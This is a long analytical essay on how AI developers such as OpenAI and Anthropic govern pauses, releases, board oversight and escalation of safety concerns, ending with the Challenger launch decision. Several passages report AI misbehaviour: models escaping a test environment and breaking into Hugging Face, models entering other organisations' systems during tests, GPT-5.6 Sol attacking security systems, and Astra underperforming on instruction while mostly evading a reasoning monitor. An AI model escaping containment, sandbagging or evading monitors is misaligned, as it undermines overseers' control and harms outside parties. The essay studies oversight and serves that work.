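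The argument that a careful developer's pause makes the world less safe holds only if the pause increases the risk from rivals by more than it removes. Suppose the careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 3. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 4 points to 3. The pause makes the world less safe only if the rival's contribution rises above 4 points, perhaps because customers and researchers move to the rival or because nobody else does the missing safety work. A pause of several years could conceivably have that effect, but a six-week pause probably could not. The argument therefore supports limiting how long a developer should pause alone better than it supports dropping the promise to pause altogether.

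Anthropic also found its old lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and now asks what a convincing argument for safety would have to show. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) also reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. This uncertainty makes it hard to apply a rule that depends on a clear finding. But a developer can also treat the threshold as crossed when in doubt, and Anthropic did something similar at the time by writing reports on the risk of sabotage for its newest models without waiting for a firm answer.

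Some promises to delay survive, for models able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

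Neither promise applies when even one careless competitor is close behind. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of showing convincingly that they are careful, there is only a 33% chance that all five will. The promises are weakest in a close race with a careless competitor, which is also when executives are under the most pressure to keep going. This follows from Anthropic's reasoning about unilateral pauses, and whether it is a flaw depends on whether that reasoning is right.

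In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This freedom has some value, but people who want to stop now have to persuade the executives, whereas under the old policy executives who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards had to amend a public document. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the change as Anthropic having "dialed back" its language, and asked whether the companies' financial ambitions would override their safety concerns.

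The old promise was also less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could change the thresholds that triggered it. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security levels had to protect against. It gave technical reasons for both changes, and they may have been good ones. The promise did make Anthropic state those reasons publicly before relying on them.

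### Keeping acceptance apart from assessment

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into "three lines of defence". The teams that build and sell a product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists form the second line, setting methods and challenging the first line's conclusions. Internal auditors form the third line, checking whether the other two are doing their jobs and reporting to the board.

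The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar scheme with four roles:

| Role | Task | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks | Executives who run research and products |
| Support and monitoring | Help with the assessment and check it | A chief risk officer or similar executive |
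| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements work | Internal auditors or outside reviewers |

Under the Code's model arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. Developers have begun to write the scheme into their policies. METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based on the Code, has a part on defining responsibilities, and OpenAI's governance framework has a section on allocating them.

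The reasoning behind such schemes is that whoever accepts a risk should not also oversee its assessment:

1. Someone who wants to release a model gains from a low estimate of its risk.
2. Whoever oversees the assessment can lower the estimate without lying, by choosing the tests, the experts and the burden of proof.
3. A person who does both can therefore approve models that an independent assessment would have stopped.
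4. So different people should do the two jobs.

The reviewer in the earlier examples passes 20% of unsafe systems. An executive who commissions three independent reviews of that quality and relies on the most favourable one will pass 48.8% of them, the same share as if any one of three reviewers could approve a release. The executive may not feel dishonest, since the favourable review may well look like the best designed.

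An obvious drawback of separating approval from testing is that the people who ran the tests know the tests' weaknesses, and some of that knowledge is lost in a summary. Aghion and Tirole's model of boards that approve what they don't understand also applies to executives. But an executive can question the testers closely without being in charge of them, so this problem seems manageable.

Risk assessment is harder to separate from risk acceptance when the people responsible for each have the same boss. OpenAI formally divides the two roles, with the Safety Advisory Group assessing risks and the chief executive deciding whether to accept them. But the chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members, renews their terms and decides the budget for safeguards. The chief executive can therefore influence the assessment through the choice of assessors.

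Anthropic breaks the rule more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, shares in accepting the risk, interprets the rules and receives reports of violations. An officer who has approved a model has a personal reason not to discover later that the approval was a mistake. But a cautious officer can directly refuse approval after a bad test result, while OpenAI's group can only try to persuade someone else to refuse. Combining these roles is dangerous mainly if the officer leans towards release, as the chief executive is likely to, because the officer's approval then adds little to the chief executive's.

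Anthropic staff can report violations to someone other than the officer. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Outside review of a Risk Report's substance is required only when the trust asks for it, or when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

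The argument is most convincing when limited to the danger from executives who can choose, pay and dismiss the people whose findings might stop them. An executive who knows the assessment well does little harm, nor does an assessor who can refuse approval. A company could reduce the danger by having someone other than those executives appoint the head of assessment, whatever its reporting structure.

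### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped afterwards. It first suspended research-cluster work in which models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at publication.

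Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, had no part in the break-in. But on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

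Fortune (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety, and linked the two-week pause to the framework's rule on Critical models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause came after the break-in and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Most likely, executives chose to pause training because of the break-in, and restricted Astra because the framework called for it.

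Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company halted only the work that fell short of its new requirements and continued smaller-scale training. OpenAI could point out that Astra was not yet officially Critical, and could argue that the new requirements were the missing standard, so work that met them could proceed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the framework as requiring a slowdown. Still, OpenAI both wrote the requirements and decided which work met them.

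In its announcements, OpenAI writes only "we" and does not name the person who ordered either pause. The framework gives final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, so one of them presumably ordered each pause. An outsider would not know which of them to ask why smaller runs could continue.

After the episode, OpenAI also gave its staff a new power to pause work. Automated monitors now check the training and testing of capable models that use tools, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The default in case of doubt is therefore to stop, whereas leadership can go ahead with a release if the Safety Advisory Group has not answered. The new power only lets staff delay one piece of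 work and gives them no say over a launch. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

Anthropic did not follow. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Without a fixed rule, a company that trusts its guardrails has no reason to pause, and the same people would again both judge the guardrails and order any pause.

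### The release of Astra

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence about Astra's abilities was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its tests and safeguards, describes how staff had the model attack a widely used browser without expert help. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 it had one that worked on the official release. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of its tests. OpenAI still put the model in the higher category, so the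 framework's reliance on overall judgement favoured caution in this case.

The case for accepting the risk rested on better safeguards. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in and turned off its usual cyber safeguards for it. Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

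When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, though the same monitor almost always caught Astra's predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if Astra attempted it covertly. The UK's AI Security Institute did not have time to finish its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

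The Critical ratings depend on tests that a model could in principle fail on purpose. Astra, for example, scored below the Critical level for biology. OpenAI had no evidence that the model was hiding anything there, and its other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Leadership still accepted some risk that the tests were misleading. It did so knowingly and OpenAI published the weakness, whereas many decisions to accept risk are less deliberate or less open.

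OpenAI reports that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. The company therefore seems to have followed its procedure in the right order. It does not name the individuals who decided, and it summarises the Safeguards Report but does not publish the group's recommendation. The group presumably favoured release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for conditions that leadership rejected.

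OpenAI does not appear to have revised the framework first. In April 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it still said it "will evolve" the framework. *Path to Astra* mentions no new version and assesses the model against the same two-part definition of Critical that OpenAI published in 2025.

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes in detail only the safeguards suited to High models and leaves the Critical standard for later. Leadership therefore decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient without a published standard to compare them with. OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to revise the framework first, and it did strengthen its actual safeguards a great deal. Revising the framework before the release might have caused a delay without making anybody safer, but the Safety Advisory Group would have reviewed the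 standard separately from the launch, when less money depended on the outcome.

OpenAI has added one check that doesn't depend on an executive's judgement each time. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), models like Astra now go through a "blocking" evaluation of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, before staff may use them internally. A failed test blocks internal use by default. The strength of this check depends on who may waive a failure, which the overview does not explain.

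### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

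In this delay, Anthropic used the freedom to pause that it had kept when it gave up its promise. The delay also shows that a company can stop without a crisis or a crossed threshold forcing it to. The 14-day wait is a different kind of restraint because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has found a danger.

Amodei made the announcement, and the policy doesn't require anyone else to agree to a pause. If both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve development plans, either of them can stop a project by withholding approval. Starting the training run in January would then require approval from both.

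## Boards, board committees and trusts

Unlike most safety officers, directors do not depend on the chief executive for their posts. They appoint the chief executive and can dismiss one who insists on a release they consider reckless. They can also rewrite the company's rules on releases or reserve certain decisions for themselves.

But directors are further from the work. Most serve part-time and know a model mainly from summaries that management has prepared, so a board can have formal authority without real authority. It can ask for more, but only if it suspects that something is missing, and management can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. During that week, management couldn't have told directors about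 the break-in even if they had asked.

A power is also less useful when it costs more to use. Suppose that halting a release would cost a company 1 unit in lost sales, and that dismissing its chief executive would cost 50, even after counting the benefit of a more careful successor. A board that can halt releases should halt any with an expected harm above 1, while a board that can only dismiss the chief executive should tolerate any with an expected harm below 50. A chief executive who understands this can push through any release below that higher threshold.

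### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the employee revolt and heavy investor pressure that followed. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

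An independent review later concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The directors could dismiss him, but they could not make anybody work for a successor or keep investing, so the people they depended on could reverse the decision by threatening to leave. A board trying to stop a dangerous model could run into the same difficulty.

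Alternatively, the directors may have used a workable power badly. They gave the public one vague reason. A board might keep more of its staff if it could show them that management had hidden a specific danger. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Under either explanation, dismissal is a poor way to hold back a single release, because it turns a disagreement about one model into a fight over who runs the company.

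### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve the riskiest releases of OpenAI's technology by either company. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without this board's approval. When The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the joint board had approved the test only afterwards. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the missing approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

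The joint Deployment Safety Board formally had a veto, but Microsoft already had the model and could run the test without anything from the board. The veto therefore worked only if Microsoft's staff remembered to ask for approval and chose to wait for it. Because the board approved the test afterwards, Microsoft also faced almost no consequences for skipping this step.

OpenAI's directors thus had one power that was too drastic to use over a single release, while the approval meant to govern such releases was easy to bypass. A board needs a power that it can use on one model without disrupting the whole company and that management cannot bypass.

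### What the 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's present arrangement comes closer to this. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and a special class of stock. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI includes these:

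- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
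- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms. It also explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The people exposed to OpenAI's models therefore have a legal representative of a kind, although only Delaware's voters elect that person.

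The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so an executive cannot answer its objections by pointing to the test results. This power is broader than any that OpenAI's safety staff hold. The framework covers only the most severe harm, but the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says the committee's work also includes the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

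The rule about the mission is harder to assess, because nobody can see which reason moved a director. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. The rule forbids a director to vote for a risky release because it would raise the share price, but the director may still argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission, or that a more careless rival would otherwise develop such AI first. The rule probably helps most in the discussion before a vote, where a cautious director can object to an argument about profits as out of order.

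The memorandum is also hard to reconcile with the framework, which OpenAI last updated before the restructuring. Under the framework, the committee may review a release that management has already approved, which sounds like a power to reverse the decision, whereas the memorandum's approval right suggests that the release has to wait for the committee. The memorandum is later and more binding, and Kolter has spoken of the committee's "final review" of models in a way that implies it comes before release. The committee therefore seems to have a veto, but OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the question.

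There is no stated procedure for overriding the committee. The nonprofit's board might narrow the committee's authority, and the memorandum requires only that the board notify California's attorney general before a material change. Abolishing the power to halt releases would breach the memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing.

### Directors who sit on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also a director of the company. The nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors therefore lay mostly with those directors themselves. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that this power would be effectively meaningless if most of them put the company first. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential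 for profits".

The overlap affects the committee too. In November 2025 it had four members (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*), and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The memorandum contains no voting rule for the committee. If the committee decides by simple majority, those three could approve a release over Kolter's objection.

The campaign's statement identifies two further weaknesses. Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This danger looks small at present because, if every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74). This protection will weaken if the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

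The other weakness is a warrant that gives the nonprofit extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign worries that this could bias the committee towards speed. The nonprofit already had a large interest in the company's growth through its existing stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the warrant adds to that interest. A disaster that ruined the company would also ruin the stake, but the nonprofit would bear only a small part of the harm to everyone else.

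The attorneys general dealt with the overlap partly by requiring annual training on directors' duties, and partly by requiring that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment satisfies the Delaware terms. The Californian terms call for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which, read literally, could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

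Christiano wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that a post with a veto doesn't always go to somebody agreeable. This may be partly because a board made the choice, rather than the chief executive whom the veto would restrain. But if the three members who sit on both boards are still on the committee, they could outvote Christiano and Kolter.

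### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. But in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that its requests for more information before the final review had delayed models many other times, and that management had not pushed back.

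This is the best evidence that a board-level body can restrain releases at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman lost within days, while the committee obtained at least two delays without a public dispute. But Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the memorandum lets the committee require them. The lack of a dispute could also mean that the committee asked only for what management would readily accept. Outsiders don't know which models it held back, for how long or why, so they cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a release that executives badly wanted. Kolter described only delays, and the committee's veto has not been publicly tested.

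Not For Private Gain's assessment of September 2026 goes through 20 commitments in the agreements. It rates OpenAI as compliant with five and presumes compliance with eight more, mostly where the public can see no sign either way. It rates three as "potentially noncompliant", and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. These bear most directly on the committee:

| Commitment | Assessment | Main reason given |
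|---|---|---|
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| Directors weigh only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents |
| The company supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff for overseeing the company |
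| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several run large customers of OpenAI or have interests in the sector |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet due | Nobody designated when the campaign wrote |

The rating on the mission is the least persuasive. The break-in is evidence that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly, but directors who thought only of the mission could also have overseen a careless company. The campaign opposed the restructuring from the start, so its suspicions deserve somewhat less weight, though it credited OpenAI for the committee's delays.

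The concern about staff is stronger. All the committee's members work part-time, and the chair is mostly entitled to the same information as the company's own directors. If management doesn't tell those directors about a problem, the chair won't learn of it either. People who worked for the committee could question engineers and read test results themselves. The memorandum allows for such staff by requiring the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

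At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so the remark is less damaging than the campaign suggests. It is still an odd description, because the nonprofit can veto the company's releases.

The break-in also raises the question of whether the committee's powers extend to decisions other than releases. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity with a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed testing. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, so its approval right might have covered these decisions about testing, but it could have used that right only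 if somebody had told it what was happening. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone did. OpenAI afterwards gave the committee oversight of its investigation.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's policy gives no committee a standing power to halt a release. The company relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026, explains that the trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors (four of seven, by Stokel-Walker's count). The trust has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters, which lets them choose the other three directors.

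The trust's influence over an ordinary release is therefore indirect. It could replace four directors, and the new majority could instruct the chief executive or appoint a new one. This would be slow, and to stop one model the trust would have to put control of the company in question, as the dismissal of Altman did. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

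Anthropic's directors also work under a looser rule than OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose. Its directors may therefore count lost revenue as a reason to release a risky model, while OpenAI's may consider it only insofar as it affects the mission. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that becoming a public company adds pressure to deliver profits.

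Much then depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped select the first ones, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Founders who care about safety may have chosen trustees who will defend it after the founders' own priorities change, but they may also have chosen people who find it hard to oppose them.

Anthropic's board must consult the trust before approving a change to the company's safety policy, but it doesn't need the trust's consent. The board could therefore remove the trust's powers under the policy against the trust's wishes, and the trust could respond only by replacing directors. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and neither the board nor the trust has a way to propose its own.

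### When the board and the trust must both approve

The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it alone.

An extra check makes sense when a decision relies on marginal risk, because executives who want to proceed can nearly always point to a competitor. Directors and trustees are better placed to ask whether Anthropic is using its rivals' conduct as an excuse.

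The rule doesn't cover every decision that relies on marginal risk. Anthropic must explain its reasoning about competitors whenever it finds the absolute risk from the industry's models high and justifies going ahead "partly" by marginal risk. It must compare its safeguards with those of its rivals, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the board and the trust have to approve the decision only when marginal risk plays a major role. When its role is smaller, the executives must give their reasons but can still decide alone. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether its role is major, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting the policy's terms, and the officer is one of the two people whose authority the rule limits.

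The board and the trust also approve reports, not releases. Risk Reports cover models that are already in use. If the trust refused to approve one, plans that depend on it should stop, but the policy does not specify what would happen to a model already on sale. The trust could at most reverse the decision to release such a model.

Requiring approval from both the board and the trust is better than requiring only one, but the two approvals are less independent than they appear. The trust elects most of the board, and both bodies read the same report, so an error in it could mislead both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, also sit on the board. If the board decides by majority, the four directors elected by the trust can block approval by voting together. If one of them sides with the other three directors, the board approves, and only the trust can still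 refuse.

The August 2026 Risk Report probably did not trigger the rule for the dangers of misaligned models or automated AI research. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report discussed both absolute and marginal risk. But Anthropic judged the absolute risk in those two areas to be low, and a developer that believes this doesn't need to argue from its competitors' behaviour. It is less clear whether the report triggered the rule for biological and chemical weapons. The rule applies only to decisions to move forward, so the training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 would not have triggered it, and activating one of the policy's promises to delay would not require the trust's approval. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

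### The trust and outside reviewers

Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. Reviewers must understand how tests of AI models can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information.

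An outside reviewer could help the trustees more than another internal approval would, because the reviewer may notice what Anthropic's staff have missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company discovered this only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's break-in. Until then, its executives didn't know about the problem and could hardly have told the trustees. thezvi cites the delay as a reason to doubt Anthropic's monitoring.

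The trust had not requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it, but outsiders reviewed parts of it on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions, but a right to veto publication is hard to reconcile with the freedom that the policy promises to formal reviewers.

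A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much better access because Anthropic shared extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A trustee who read only the executives' conclusion would have missed this disagreement about how close the company was to a danger it had promised to watch for.

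METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. Under the policy's formal procedure, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. This schedule is faster, but the board and the trust may still decide before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished first and may later require it. Until then, trustees whose approval is necessary can wait for the review, because the rule requires their explicit approval.

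## How a concern is escalated

Escalation means passing a decision or concern to a higher or outside authority. It is needed because directors, trustees and chief executives can't act on a danger until they know about it, and the first person to notice it is usually much more junior. Unlike a veto, escalation doesn't decide anything by itself. If an engineer takes a bad test result to the board, the directors may still approve the release.

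### Risk levels, appeals and alarms

Some escalation is automatic. When a risk rating passes a set threshold, the decision moves to someone more senior even if everybody agrees, as in the American military's scheme for accepting hazards. In an appeal, either side in a dispute asks someone above both of them to settle it. People can also raise an alarm outside the normal chain of command, usually because they think people in it are overlooking or hiding a danger.

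A company has to settle the same six points for each. These rules would suit an AI developer reasonably well, though having some time limit matters more than its exact length:

| | Level of risk | Appeal | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rating passes a set line | Either side rejects the other's decision | Anyone suspects that the chain is missing or hiding a danger |
| Recipient | The acceptance authority for that level | The lowest manager above both sides | A director or someone else outside the chain |
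| Time limit | Before exposure begins | Two working days at each level | One day to reply, or an hour if harm is imminent |
| Default on silence | The risk remains unaccepted | The dispute moves up a level | The alarm goes to a second recipient |
| Evidence passed on | The full assessment, including earlier ratings | One document with both sides' arguments | The original material, with the sender's name only if they agree |
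| Does work stop? | Yes | The disputed step waits | Only if a pause costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent |

The file should include earlier ratings because a manager can avoid automatic escalation by having a hazard re-rated as less serious. Both sides should be able to appeal. Otherwise, a product manager who thinks the safety team is being unreasonable will complain to the chief executive in private, and the safety team will have no chance to answer.

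The hardest decision is whether to stop work for an alarm, because most alarms turn out to be false. Suppose one in twenty is real, pausing for a day does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a real danger for a day does 100. Pausing then prevents 5 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. If a real danger did only 10 units of harm a day, pausing would prevent half a unit on average, and work should continue while somebody investigates. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its automated monitors makes stopping the default, which suits the more dangerous case.

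### How concerns get lost

If a concern has to pass through four levels of management, and each level passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

If there is also a direct channel to the top that works half the time, independently of the chain, a concern fails to arrive only when both routes fail. That happens in 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30%, of cases, so the concern arrives about 70% of the time. To match that without the direct channel, each manager would have to pass on 92% of concerns. Removing two of the four levels instead would raise the share of concerns that arrive to only 64%.

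The two routes will rarely be fully independent, because a concern that managers don't want to hear is often one that staff don't want to raise. Suppose 30% of concerns are so unwelcome that nobody will send them by either route, while the chain still delivers 41% of all concerns and the direct channel 50%. Together they deliver only 62%. The missing concerns are likely to be the ones that threaten an important launch.

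Managers can also weaken a concern without suppressing it. If an engineer estimates a 10% chance of a serious failure and four managers in turn each lower the figure by a fifth, the chief executive receives an estimate of about 4%. A chief executive who would stop a release at 5% would allow this one. Sending the engineer's own report along with the summaries prevents this, if someone senior reads it.

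### Too many alarms

Managers help when they hold back trivial complaints, because chief executives have little time. Suppose staff raise 500 concerns a year, five of them serious, and each of the four levels passes on 80% of serious concerns and 30% of minor ones. About two serious concerns and four minor ones reach the top, and the executives can easily study all six.

With a direct channel that delivers half the serious concerns and a fifth of the minor ones, executives receive on average 3.5 serious concerns and 102 minor ones a year. If they have time to study only 30 concerns and cannot tell in advance which matter, they will study about one serious concern a year, fewer than before the channel existed.

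One remedy is to have a few people outside the chain sort the direct reports. If these sorters pass on 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the minor ones, the executives receive about 3.4 serious concerns and 14 minor ones, few enough to study them all. The sorters must be independent of the teams that want to launch, or the direct channel just adds another level to the chain.

Punishing people for false alarms would also reduce the number of false alarms, but it would deter people from raising concerns they should raise. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe should report it, even though nine out of ten such reports will be false alarms.

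### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for a very cold night, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the O-rings, rubber seals in the rockets' joints, too stiff to hold back hot gas. The Rogers Commission reconstructed what followed in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

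NASA managed the shuttle on four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV, and the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, was at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at headquarters, was at Level I.

1. In a telephone conference, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch.
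2. Marshall's managers objected. One said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data didn't show that cold was to blame. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.
3. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
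4. Four managers, including Lund, voted to recommend launching. They did not poll the engineers.
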